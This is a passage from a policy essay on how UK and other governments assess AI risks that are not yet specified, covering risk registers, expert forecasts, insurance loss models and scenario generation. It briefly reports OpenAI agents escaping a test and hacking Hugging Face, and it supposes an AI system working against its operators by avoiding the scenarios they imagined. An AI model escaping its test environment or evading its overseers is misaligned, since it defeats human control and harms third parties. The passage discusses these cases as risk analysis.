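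According to *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (UK government, 2026), departments now assess accidents and natural hazards over five years, but still use two years for malicious threats, which change faster. The guide's description of the method gives no minimum probability, and its lowest likelihood band covers anything under 0.2%.

The old probability floor would not have excluded AI by itself. The floor was a chance of 1 in 100,000 a year, or about 0.005% over five years. Even a sceptic's estimate of a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious AI accident in that period would be 20 times higher. The floor also took no account of an event's size, so it could exclude an event that would kill everyone in the UK, about 69 million people, even with an expected toll of nearly 700 deaths a year.

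Two other requirements matter more. The methods paper lists "not enough evidence to be able to assess it" among the reasons for leaving a risk out and placing it "under review". Every included risk also needs a scenario detailed enough to score, with figures for deaths, injuries, evacuations and the loss of water or power. No department could produce those figures for an AI risk that cannot yet be specified.

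But the register does include one danger whose cause nobody knows. "Disease X" is the World Health Organization's name for a future pandemic from an unknown pathogen. British officials rate its impact as catastrophic and its likelihood as 5–25%, assuming that up to half the population falls ill. Since they can't specify the cause, they specify the consequences. Before Covid-19 they based the pandemic scenario on influenza, but the plans now cover all five routes by which a disease can spread.

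An equivalent entry for AI would be harder to write. History gives a rough rate for pandemics, and any pathogen that causes one will fill hospitals and keep people off work. AI has no such record, and the consequences would depend on which systems failed. Still, disease X shows that the register's rules allow an entry whose mechanism is unknown, as long as its result can be described.

### Where officials put AI instead

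AI first appeared in the National Risk Register in 2023, and Tech Monitor reported that critics accused ministers of not knowing how to respond to it. That edition dropped "chronic" risks, which weaken a country over years, and assessed only "acute" ones such as floods and attacks. The Cabinet Office said the government was setting up a new process for chronic risks. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, wanted the assessment of chronic risks to look 15 to 25 years ahead and include extreme risks.

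The UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis* of July 2025 covers 26 risks, including AI. It doesn't score their probability, on the grounds that probabilistic methods work less well for long-lasting problems that affect whole systems. Instead, officials collected evidence, ran workshops about possible futures, and mapped which risks would make others worse. In principle this approach suits AI well, because a danger can be included without a probability or a worst case.

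The four-page AI entry mostly covers harms that people can already describe, such as biased outputs, fraud, disinformation, job losses and the possibility that frontier AI will help someone design a biological weapon. The long-term uncertainties it lists are employment and an arms race between countries. Loss of control doesn't appear, even though the entry's stated focus is the most capable models.

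The workshop method may partly explain this. Under the analysis's instructions for organisations that want to run their own sessions, groups should look beyond what seems likely but avoid "overly utopian or dystopian perspectives", because the future will probably be a mix of good and bad. This is sensible advice for a council planning its workforce, but it will tend to steer groups away from catastrophe. The register's worst-case scenarios have a similar bias, since departments exclude "highly unlikely extremes" when they write them.

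A risk can also end up on neither list. A gradual loss of human influence, of the sort Kasirzadeh describes, would count as chronic. An abrupt escape by an AI system would be acute, but it can't go on the acute list without an agreed scenario.

In February 2026 the Cabinet Office received a parliamentary question about whether the next register would include loss-of-control scenarios. In his reply, *Artificial Intelligence* (Jarvis, 2026), the minister Dan Jarvis did not promise that it would. He pointed to the Chronic Risks Analysis and to a separate AI risk register in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which does include them. He gave no details of the scenarios or of how likely the department thinks they are.

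The *National Risk Register 2026* (UK government, 2026) came out on 14 July with 95 entries. Defence Online (2026) reported seven new risks, including cyber attacks on water infrastructure, interference in democracy, and a "digital resilience failure" that draws on the global IT outage of July 2024. None of the seven is an AI risk in its own right. The guide still classes AI as a chronic risk and treats it mainly as something that makes other risks worse, for example by automating cyber attacks and lowering the skill they require. At each update, the department that owns a risk has to show how AI and the other chronic risks affect it.

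### What each placement gains and loses

The main advantage of putting a risk on the national register is that a lead department must then make sure there are plans for preventing the event, responding to it and recovering afterwards. In addition, 38 local resilience forums prepare for emergencies in their own areas. An entry doesn't come with a budget, but it scores the risk on the same grid as floods and pandemics, and a minister who wants money for it can show the Treasury that score.

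Researchers in Australia have shown that loss of control can be placed on that grid. The Strategist's *AI's national-security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025) describes how 64 experts used the UK's method to score five AI threats. They estimated a 10–20% chance that a loss of control would do at least "moderate" harm in Australia within five years. The researchers considered it comparable to a pandemic on the UK's scale, in both likelihood and consequences. However, "moderate" harm starts at ten deaths or about $20 million in damage, so the 10–20% figure is not an estimate of the chance that a loss of control ends civilisation.

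The existing register also divides AI up. Cyber officials think about AI-assisted hacking and health officials about AI-designed pathogens, but nobody has to think about the remaining risks. The Strategist article criticises the same gap in Australia, which has separate regulators for AI in medical devices and AI in aircraft but none for general-purpose AI.

With a separate AI register, one team has to look at the whole range of AI risks. DSIT set up such a team, the Central AI Risk Function, in autumn 2023. Its staff can keep a loss-of-control scenario on their list without first showing that it outranks a flood. But they have no authority over hospitals or power companies, and local planners work from the national assessment. The department that holds the register has also been promoting the AI industry. In one sentence of his answer, Jarvis promised both to protect citizens from advanced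 AI and to maximise AI's potential for growth. A department with both aims may not push very hard for money to study a danger from that industry.

Governments also reorganise their departments. *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), a letter from the chair of the Commons science committee, shows that by September 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, worked in both the Cabinet Office and a merged Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. If only one department uses a register, whoever inherits the register after a reorganisation has to decide again how much it matters.

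The scientific body has attracted by far the most attention. On 29 November 2026 the AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the letter's statement that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently does what its developers intend. Burnham had the letter published the next day and announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. Scientists can report ignorance as a finding, but the same warning would be hard to get onto the national register, where a lack of evidence is a reason to leave a risk out.

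Government spending on these risks is harder to trace. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), the latest Budget provided another £500 million for testing frontier AI, for AI-powered cyber defences, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, on top of £200 million from the last Spending Review. The announcement doesn't break the total down, and most of the purposes it names concern cyber attacks, which officials can already describe.

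The institute can study a danger but can't make anyone act on it. In January 2025 the government said it intended to give the institute a basis in law, and a year later it had published no bill. In the announcement, Burnham asks companies to be transparent and offers them the institute's help with testing. In July 2026 several OpenAI agents got out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and the committee chair's letter to Narayan questions whether voluntary commitments are still enough after that. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes the institute as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow louder, because it also keeps the UK in touch with American and Chinese developments. The institute's scope also has gaps. In a written answer from March 2026, Narayan listed its subjects as cyber misuse, chemical or biological risks and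 autonomous AI capabilities. Autonomy is a broad subject, but a strange effect on financial markets, for example, would not obviously fall under any of these.

The UK now uses all three placements, and the handover between them is probably the weakest point. If the institute notices something odd in a model, someone has to turn that into a scenario, and someone else has to plan for it. One link is Jade Leung, whom the government made both vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to its AI Taskforce in September 2026 (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). The new Cabinet committee could provide a more reliable link if one of its ministers had a standing duty to respond to the institute's findings.

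### Whether a separate category is a mistake

Some people who work on catastrophic risk think that AI mostly acts through dangers governments already know. The Federation of American Scientists and the Future of Life Institute, two American nonprofits, spent 18 months studying how AI affects nuclear weapons, biosecurity, cyber security and the armed forces. In *AI Didn't Invent Existential Risk* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), Angela Kellett writes that AI "changes the speed, scale, complexity, and interaction" of existing risks. If so, experts on biological weapons should deal with AI-assisted biological weapons, since a new AI office would know less about the subject. The UK's 2026 register follows much the same reasoning.

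Kellett is right about most of the AI dangers that anyone has described. But the project looked for AI in four established fields, so it was unlikely to find a danger that belongs to none of them. Kellett also says only that AI doesn't "simply" introduce a new category of risk, which means it could also do that. And if AI changes how risks interact, this is awkward for a system that gives each risk to a different owner. Under the older UK method, officials scored single events but not several happening at once.

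Another objection is that attention to vague dangers comes at the expense of present harms. ITPro's *The UK government's AI goals are being stifled by 'apocalyptic concerns'* reports that a House of Lords committee wanted more attention paid to cyber attacks, child abuse material, terrorist content and disinformation. Its chair, Baroness Stowell, warned against missing opportunities out of caution about "far-off and improbable risks". Ministers' time is certainly limited, and any they spend on runaway AI is unavailable for problems such as child abuse material.

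"Improbable" was a fair summary of what many experts thought. The Government Office for Science wrote in 2023, in *Future risks of frontier AI annex A*, that many of them considered an existential threat highly unlikely, although there was too little evidence to rule one out. "Far-off" now seems less accurate. The institute's letter describes companies already using AI to develop new models, and Faisal reports that OpenAI valued its research agents' work in September 2026 at roughly twice its researchers' pay, excluding shares. The security services had started to take an interest by October 2025, when Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, said that it would be "reckless" to ignore AI's potential to cause harm, while making clear that he was not predicting the scenarios seen in films.

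Present harms can also crowd out risks that cannot yet be specified. In the Chronic Risks Analysis, officials gave all of AI a single four-page entry, and the harms they could describe took up nearly all of it. When both kinds share an entry, harms with victims and statistics will nearly always get more space than harms without them. Separate categories protect present harms too. Bengio and colleagues could leave bias and privacy out of their 2026 report partly because the UN panel was going to cover the broader concerns.

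A more practical worry is that a separate AI office would give other teams an excuse to ignore AI. If the cyber team can assume that the AI team is dealing with AI, it may stop asking how AI changes its own work. The register currently guards against this by requiring every owner to consider AI, and a new category should not replace that rule. A small category for dangers that no existing owner would pick up would be enough. Officials would move a danger out of it as soon as somebody worked out the mechanism, or drop the danger if it turned out to be impossible. The category would cost little and be fairly easy to audit, because anyone could ask what had entered and left it in the past year.

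A separate category would also need a clear boundary. In 2025 RAND, which the government had commissioned to study emergency preparedness for loss of control, recommended that governments and developers first agree on what loss of control means and how to detect it. Without that agreement, two departments could each believe the other was responsible.

### What the late-2026 initiatives commit anyone to

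By the end of 2026, international discussion had moved well beyond Bletchley in tone, but much less in obligations. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. They accepted no deadlines or common limit on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The promise to share alerts is the most useful part for unspecified risks, since a company can report an incident it cannot explain.

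Two weeks later, Guterres called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). A secretary-general can't require countries to do this, so the deadline is not binding.

Burnham's "Manchester Compact" is still a proposal, which Britain hopes to agree during its presidency of the G20 in 2027. It has four parts:

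- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and out of the hands of bad actors.

The first part doesn't depend on any particular mechanism, so it suits a danger that nobody can describe. The institute's letter says nobody knows how to guarantee that part. The institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

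*Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that the British government is putting international agreement ahead of a dedicated AI law. The firmest legal duties in Burnham's announcement come from the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would require organisations to report serious cyber attacks within 24 hours and raise fines for those that cut corners.

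## Estimating how likely and how large an unimagined harm is

A department that wants to put a risk on the UK's register has to score its likelihood and impact, and a Treasury official deciding how much to spend on it will want similar numbers. When nobody can describe the danger, officials have to estimate its likelihood and impact indirectly. They can ask experts for a judgment, model losses as an insurer would, or use a log of past incidents to estimate how much the log is still missing.

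### Asking experts

In late 2025 researchers at MIT and elsewhere ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. Of the 272 experts from 37 countries who took part, 214 completed all three rounds (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*). They considered 24 categories of AI risk, which earlier work had condensed from 1,725 risks in existing frameworks. For each category they knew well, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the collapse of democracy worldwide.

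Assuming that companies and governments carry on as they are, the experts gave catastrophe an average probability of at least 10% in 18 of the 24 categories. The average was highest, at 21.5%, for "dangerous capabilities". This category is the closest to an unspecified risk because it covers abilities such as deception and self-copying, regardless of how they lead to mass harm. When the experts assumed cost-effective countermeasures, the average for this category fell to 12%, but no category fell below 5%.

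The combined probability of the 18 categories depends on how much they overlap. If they were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9^18, or about 85%. But one event could count in several categories, and if they overlapped completely, the combined chance would be no higher than the largest single figure, 21.5%. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for a combined probability, and they warn readers not to infer a high one.

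The threshold is also lower than the word "catastrophic" suggests, since a single bad hurricane can cost more than $100 billion. The researchers first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, then raised it because some of the risks already cost more than that every year. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study, argues that most risk frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years as "intolerable". That label is surely right for a million deaths, but the survey doesn't show how much of the 10% refers to deaths rather than money.

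People who worry about AI are probably more likely to answer a long survey about its risks. The researchers invited 826 experts, directly or through colleagues, and 163 completed the survey.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of over 300 experts, 60 "superforecasters" (people with unusually good records at predicting world events) and 1,400 members of the public every month (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). In May and June 2026 it asked for the chance that AI causes a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the world's population dies within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' median answers for slow and rapid AI progress, and its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives their overall figures for the two nearer dates.

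| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| No assumption | 0.3% | 2% | not given |

MIT's estimate for 2030, 21.5%, is about 70 times the panel's 0.3%. Different definitions probably explain most of the gap. The panel's definition requires the deaths of a tenth of humanity, more than 800 million people, and no amount of financial damage would count. When the institute asked about a much smaller event, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by 2050, the median expert said 62% and the median superforecaster 70%. An official therefore can't use a probability of "AI catastrophe" without knowing how the term was defined.

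The institute's question suits unspecified risks better in one respect, because it defines the outcome but not how it happens. An expert who suspects that something unforeseen could kill a tenth of humanity can include that possibility in their answer. In the MIT study, experts had to fit any such suspicion into one of 24 categories, all drawn from risks that somebody had already written down.

In older surveys, informed people gave very different estimates. In 2022 the institute ran a tournament in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent months trying to persuade one another. According to 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, the experts finished with a 6% estimate of the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100, and the superforecasters with 1%. The median estimate for extinction caused by AI was 3% among AI experts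 and 0.38% among superforecasters. In a later project, the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%.

Estimates also depend on how the question is worded. In a public survey accompanying the 2022 tournament, the median estimate of extinction risk fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million when the researchers phrased the question differently. Experts' answers presumably vary less with wording, but they can also be misreported. According to comments on Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute had to revise its first report on the panel because it had presented the answers to one question as ordinary probabilities, when the question had asked people to predict how the panel would later judge AI progress.

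Since September 2026 the institute has also put such questions to AI models. Every week, each model searches the web, reads what it finds and submits a probability with its reasons (Forecasting Research Institute, *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, 2026). This is cheaper than a panel and reflects news sooner. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) notes that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions. Questions about unprecedented catastrophes are among the least traditional, and the paper notes that researchers still need to learn how the forecasters' accuracy declines as questions become less traditional.

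### A separate figure for the unforeseen

Few people have tried to estimate the probability of unforeseen risks separately. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) gives a chance of about 1 in 30 that an unforeseen human-made risk will cause an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. That is the same as Ord's estimate for engineered pandemics and a third of the 1 in 10 for AI that does not share human goals. Ord warned that any of these estimates could easily be three times too high or too low, which for unforeseen risks means a range of about 1% to 10%.

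The 1 in 30 figure covers every technology, including ones that nobody has invented yet, so it is not an estimate for AI. Some of the unforeseen ways AI could go wrong would presumably fall under the AI figure instead. The 1 in 30 is also a considered guess. It is useful mainly because an analyst who adds up only the named risks gives unforeseen ones a probability of zero by default.

Some evidence suggests that people underestimate how much belongs in a leftover category. In a 1978 experiment, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed one group a chart of reasons why a car might fail to start, ending with "all other problems", and showed another group the same chart with several major reasons removed. The share that the second group assigned to "all other problems" should have been about six times the first group's, to account for the missing causes, but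 it was only about double. Experienced mechanics made much the same mistake. Someone reading a list of 24 AI risks is in a similar position, except that there is no complete list to check it against.

### How forecasts about AI have turned out

No one can score a forecast of extinction, but many other forecasts about AI can now be scored. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of these forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

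Some of the misses were large. Todd predicted in August 2025 that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. That was higher than most of the institute's panel expected, but models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 published AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI model's solution to a Millennium Prize problem, the Navier–Stokes problem. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027.

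Some forecasts have been accurate. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* looked at a different group, whose median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, almost exactly right. Their forecast for Cybench, a test of hacking skill, was 20 percentage points too low. Earlier, 352 AI researchers had forecast the dates of 32 milestones. About six years later, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* found that their forecasts, taken together, had been "just right".

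Overconfidence is a more consistent fault. Carlini, in *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, asked people for ranges they were 90% sure would contain the answer. On one question, about programming contests, the ranges were so narrow and scattered that no answer could fall within more than half of them. People who are overconfident about programming contests are probably also overconfident about catastrophes, where nothing will correct them.

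Todd's findings bear on the catastrophe figures because the panel's answers depend on how fast AI improves. The experts' overall figure for 2050 is 2%, compared with 1% if progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. This is roughly as if they gave rapid progress a one-in-four chance, though medians don't strictly combine this way and progress could fall between the two scenarios. Someone who read Todd and raised that chance to three in four would get 4%, and someone certain of rapid progress would get 5%. A mistake about speed could therefore double the estimate, but it can't explain why one informed group says 20% and another 0.12%. The groups mostly disagree about what very capable AI would do to the world, which no benchmark has tested yet.

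### Modelling the losses

Insurers rarely ask an expert for one overall probability. They estimate how often each type of loss occurs and how much it costs, then add up the results. Carpenter and colleagues, whose division of events into observed, imagined and unimagined ones came up earlier, apply this to AI with a standard insurance model called a compound Poisson process:

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

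X(t) is the total loss up to time t, N(t) is the number of harmful events by then, and each Z is the loss from one event. Events occur at random at an average rate of λ per year, and the time since the last event doesn't help predict when the next will occur. If the average loss per event is ξ, the expected loss per year is λ × ξ. For observed events, an analyst can estimate λ by dividing the number of events by the number of years, and ξ by averaging their losses.

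Neither sum works for events that have never happened. Carpenter and colleagues propose that an agency write a detailed scenario and send it to a separate group of underwriters, who estimate how often such an event would occur and what it would cost. The agency adds the result to the figure for observed events, publishes the total and starts on another scenario. They call the total the "process-knowable risk estimate". For the expected losses it comes to:

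estimate = λ_O × ξ_O + λ_I × ξ_I

O stands for observed events and I for imagined ones, and each type has its own product. An analyst who looks only at the record of observed events leaves out the product for imagined ones. Carpenter and colleagues also consider an analyst who notices a fraction π of the imagined risk without any formal exercise. That analyst's error is (π − 1) × λ_I × ξ_I, which is negative unless π is 1.

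An example makes the size of the error clearer. All the numbers below are invented.

| Event | Class | Frequency | Loss per event | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted fraud | Observed | 20 a year | $5 million | $100 million |
| An attack by AI agents shuts down a regional power grid | Imagined | Once in 50 years | $10 billion | $200 million |
| A fault in a widely used model stops payments for a week | Imagined | Once in 200 years | $40 billion | $200 million |
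| Something nobody has thought of | Unimagined | Once in 1,000 years | $1 trillion | $1 billion |

An analyst working only from the record would report $100 million a year. Adding the two imagined events gives $500 million, so the first figure is 80% too low. An analyst whose informal estimate captured a quarter of the imagined risk would report $200 million, still $300 million short. More years of data would help little, because the chance that neither imagined event occurs in a given decade is e^(−0.25), or about 78%, so the record will probably look reassuring for at least ten years.

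The error in the spread is much larger than the error in the average. If every event costs exactly the amount in the table, the standard deviation of yearly losses is about $22 million for fraud alone and about $3.2 billion with the imagined events included. The first grid failure would ruin an insurer that based its reserves on the fraud-only figure.

If the last row were included, the true expected loss would be $1.5 billion a year, three times the agency's estimate. The method leaves that row out by design, and nobody could fill it in outside an invented example. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that people who have gone through many scenarios may become overconfident and underestimate what remains.

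The frequencies and losses for imagined events are also expert judgments, with the same weaknesses as the surveys. If the underwriters had estimated that the grid attack would happen once in five years instead of once in 50, its expected loss would have been $2 billion and the total $2.3 billion. Leaving out real events always biases the total down, but including impossible or exaggerated ones biases it up. Carpenter and colleagues therefore want the underwriters to be independent of the scenario writers, who have an incentive to make their stories frightening. Independent underwriters can still judge that a frightening event will almost never happen.

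Several of the model's assumptions fit AI badly. The scenarios must not overlap, or the same loss will be counted twice, but an attack on a power grid could also stop payments. Disasters also tend to cluster, for example when many attackers start using the same new exploit. Carpenter and colleagues think the model can be adapted for clustering. A harder problem is that an AI system working against its operators might avoid the scenarios they had imagined, in which case publishing those scenarios would make other events more likely.

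The method also excludes slow changes by design, so until the final collapse it would miss most of the accumulative route that Kasirzadeh describes. And it requires a finite average loss, so anyone who treats human extinction as infinitely bad can't use it.

### Counting the types seen only once

It is possible to estimate how much is missing from a list without imagining any of the missing items. Alan Turing devised the basic method while breaking German codes at Bletchley Park, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. Ecologists use it to judge how many of the animals in a forest belong to species they haven't caught yet. The Good–Turing estimate is:

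chance that the next item is of a new type ≈ number of types seen exactly once ÷ total number of items

Suppose a regulator has logged 200 AI incidents, and 30 types of incident appear only once in the log. The chance that the next incident is of a new type is then about 30 ÷ 200, or 15%.

Of the 200 incidents in the log, 30 are of a type that appears only once. Each of those 30 would have surprised someone who had seen only the other 199. If the next incident comes from the same source as the earlier ones, the chance that it will be of a type not yet in the log should be about 15%.

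With 200 incidents, the estimate is rough. If another 20 types appeared exactly twice, a standard approximation gives a margin of about eight percentage points either way, so the true chance probably lies between 7% and 23%. Even so, the chance of seeing at least one new type in the next ten incidents would be nearly 80%.

The 15% estimate doesn't measure how bad the new type would be. The formula uses only counts, so the result is the same whether the 30 rare incidents were spelling mistakes or deaths. The estimate also mostly reflects mild surprises. If one incident in a million were a catastrophe of an unknown type, such catastrophes would account for only 0.0001 of the 15 percentage points, and the estimate would look the same without them.

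The estimate also depends on how the incidents are categorized. Filing all 200 incidents under "AI failure" gives an estimate of zero, while treating each one as unique gives 100%. Both calculations are arithmetically correct, so a regulator who publishes such an estimate should set the categories in advance and publish them too. Missing reports can also distort the estimate, especially if companies don't report their strangest incidents.

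The most serious problem with using this estimate for AI is that it assumes the next incident comes from the same source as the last 200. A forest usually has much the same animals from one month to the next, but AI companies release new models every few months and connect them to new tools. If the log comes from chatbots that could only answer questions, the 15% doesn't apply to agents that can run code and contact other computers. Twenty years of chatbot incidents would have made the estimate more precise, but no more relevant to the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

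The figure is still useful for comparing releases. A regulator could calculate it for each generation of systems and watch whether it falls as testers gain experience. If it stays high, testers are still finding new kinds of failure about as fast as when they started, which is a reason to be cautious about systems that could do more damage.

### Whether governments should use the numbers

Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, mocks people who find the subject too complicated to think through and "just make up a number" instead. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) made the full case against such numbers in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that none of them works for existential risk from AI.

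One way to estimate a risk is to look at similar past events, as a car insurer does, but no past event resembles extinction by AI closely enough. Another is to calculate from a reliable theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroids because they have seen thousands of small impacts and understand the physics well enough to work out how often a large one should occur. AI risk depends on inventions and political decisions, for which there is no such theory. That leaves personal judgment, which varies widely. In the 2022 tournament, the top quarter of AI experts put the chance of extinction by AI at 12% or more, at least a hundred times the near-zero estimates from the bottom quarter of superforecasters.

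Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record on other questions does not justify trusting a forecaster about rare dangers, because no realistic record could show whether the forecaster exaggerates them. They imagine one forecaster who always reports the true probability, and another who does the same unless it is below 1%, in which case they report 1%. The second would overstate a one-in-a-million danger by a factor of 10,000. But almost all of their forecasts would match, so telling the two apart would take about a hundred million forecasts with one common scoring rule and about a trillion with another.

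This is a strong argument against treating any particular figure as a measurement. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that the figures are probably too high is weaker. They point out that people drawn to AI safety are likely to be worried about AI already, and that common scoring rules penalize a forecaster far more for calling a real danger impossible than for overstating it. Both are good reasons to expect some exaggeration. But Narayanan and Kapoor don't discuss the opposite biases, because they think the burden of proof falls on people who want to restrict others' freedom. That is a political position, and an official could accept it without believing that the risk is small.

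They advise governments that use any estimates to prefer the superforecasters', since past research found that trained forecasters do better than subject experts. That advice also looks less secure than it did in 2024, because Todd found that subject experts did better on the speed of AI progress. Being right about benchmarks doesn't make someone right about extinction, but Todd's finding removes one reason for automatically taking the superforecasters' lower number.

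The main reply is that a government which refuses to estimate a risk still has to decide what to do about it, and the decision implies a number. Suppose a safety measure costs $1 billion and would halve the chance of a disaster that would cost $10 trillion. It is worth buying if:

p × 0.5 × $10 trillion > $1 billion

The measure is worth the money whenever the chance of the disaster without it is above 0.02%. A minister who rejects it as not worth the money is acting as if the chance were lower than that, even if the minister calls the probability unknowable.

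The implied number is only a limit, though, and the minister may have another reason for saying no. The measure might be unfair to small companies, the public might reject it, or the minister might use a decision rule that doesn't involve probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor's deepest objection is another such reason. They think a government should be able to justify burdensome restrictions to the people subject to them, and that even a sincere guess is a poor justification. But the same standard applies to their own proposals. They write that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and a reader commenting on the essay asked how they could know this if nobody can estimate that risk.

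*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a response by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, argues that stating a probability also makes people accountable, because others can check who has been right about AI progress. A politician who says the risk is "real but manageable" can never be proved wrong. Checking works for forecasts about next year's models, which Narayanan and Kapoor also support, but not for forecasts of extinction.

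Policymakers may not need an exact figure. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has quoted a risk researcher as saying that people should care about the probability of doom only as it relates to specific decisions. In the example above, someone who puts the disaster at 0.1% and someone who puts it at 20% would both buy the $1 billion measure. They would disagree about a $500 billion measure, which is worth buying only if the probability is above 10%.

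## Searching for mechanisms nobody has yet described

Carpenter and colleagues propose a loss model in which an event counts only once somebody has imagined it, so people have to invent harms deliberately and work out which deserve attention. They call this "dark speculation". A team collects seeds, such as odd incidents or experts' worries, and writes one up as a scenario. It then varies the scenario, invites outsiders to challenge it, sends it to a separate group that estimates the losses, and starts again with another seed.

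An insurer, a charity or a government agency could run the procedure. Carpenter and colleagues want a permanent institution to run it, because no single company has much reason to pay for a scenario that helps everyone who reads it.

### The worst event so far

Taleb named the Lucretius problem after a Roman poet, who wrote that a fool thinks the tallest mountain they have seen is the tallest in the world. The designers of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant made the same mistake. They planned for a tsunami of 3.1 metres because a 1960 earthquake in Chile had sent a wave of that height to a nearby port. The operator later raised the figure to 5.7 metres. The wave that hit the plant in March 2011 was about 14 metres high.

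The record misleads even when nothing about the world is changing. Suppose an analyst has *m* years of records and wants to know the chance that at least one of the next *n* years will be worse than all of them. If every year is alike, the worst of the *m* + *n* years is equally likely to be any of them, so the chance is:

*n* / (*m* + *n*)

With four years of AI incidents on file, the chance of a new worst year within the next four is 50% if the underlying risk stays the same. The real chance is probably higher, because the systems are becoming more capable and more people rely on them. This calculation doesn't estimate how much worse the new record would be. To estimate that, someone has to describe a possible event.

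### The Atlanta exercise

The US Treasury already runs part of this procedure through the terrorism insurance programme that produced the Atlanta car bomb scenario. In it, the blast spreads caesium up to 200 metres, and the wind carries it about 10 kilometres north-east in a widening wedge. Insurers estimate property damage, lost business and workers' compensation within that area, and may assume every employee there needs medical care.

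The scenario includes these details so that losses can be estimated. At 11 a.m. on a Tuesday, the offices are full. If the bomb went off at 3 a.m., compensation claims would almost disappear, while property damage would hardly change. Moving the explosion to Wednesday would not change the estimate. Carpenter and colleagues leave open how much detail is enough, but a reasonable test is whether changing a detail would change the estimate.

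The exercise has limits as a model for AI. The Treasury mainly asks insurers to estimate losses, so they don't have to estimate how often such a bomb would go off, which is harder. The harm is also confined to Atlanta, whereas a fault in a widely used AI model could appear everywhere at once. To estimate the damage, an underwriter would need to know who depends on that model. Insurers have a list of the buildings they cover, but according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), data on where AI models are used is limited, and researchers often piece it together from surveys and voluntary reports.

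### Gathering seeds

Databases of AI incidents are the obvious place to start. Ziosi and colleagues warn that many of them depend on voluntary reports, so they may contain the incidents that got the most publicity and miss more frequent or more serious ones. Published lists of AI risks also help, but they take a long time to compile and can look complete when they aren't. Companies' own safety frameworks mostly cover what a model can do and tends to do. They cover less of what people connect it to, so those connections are a good place for a search team to look.

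Users sometimes notice a problem before anyone else. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) cites an analysis of a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, where discussion of emotional dependence rose sharply nearly six months before journalists reported on it. The analysis was retrospective, however, and it is much easier to find an important topic in a forum when you already know what to look for.

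A team can also generate seeds by asking an unusual question. Carpenter and colleagues mention a case that Fabio Urbina and colleagues described in 2022. Urbina's company designed medicines with an AI model, MegaSyn, that penalised molecules likely to be toxic. While preparing a conference talk on misuse, the team changed the penalty to a reward. Within six hours the model had produced 40,000 candidate molecules, including the nerve agent VX. The researchers had worked in the field for decades and wrote that the idea had never struck them before.

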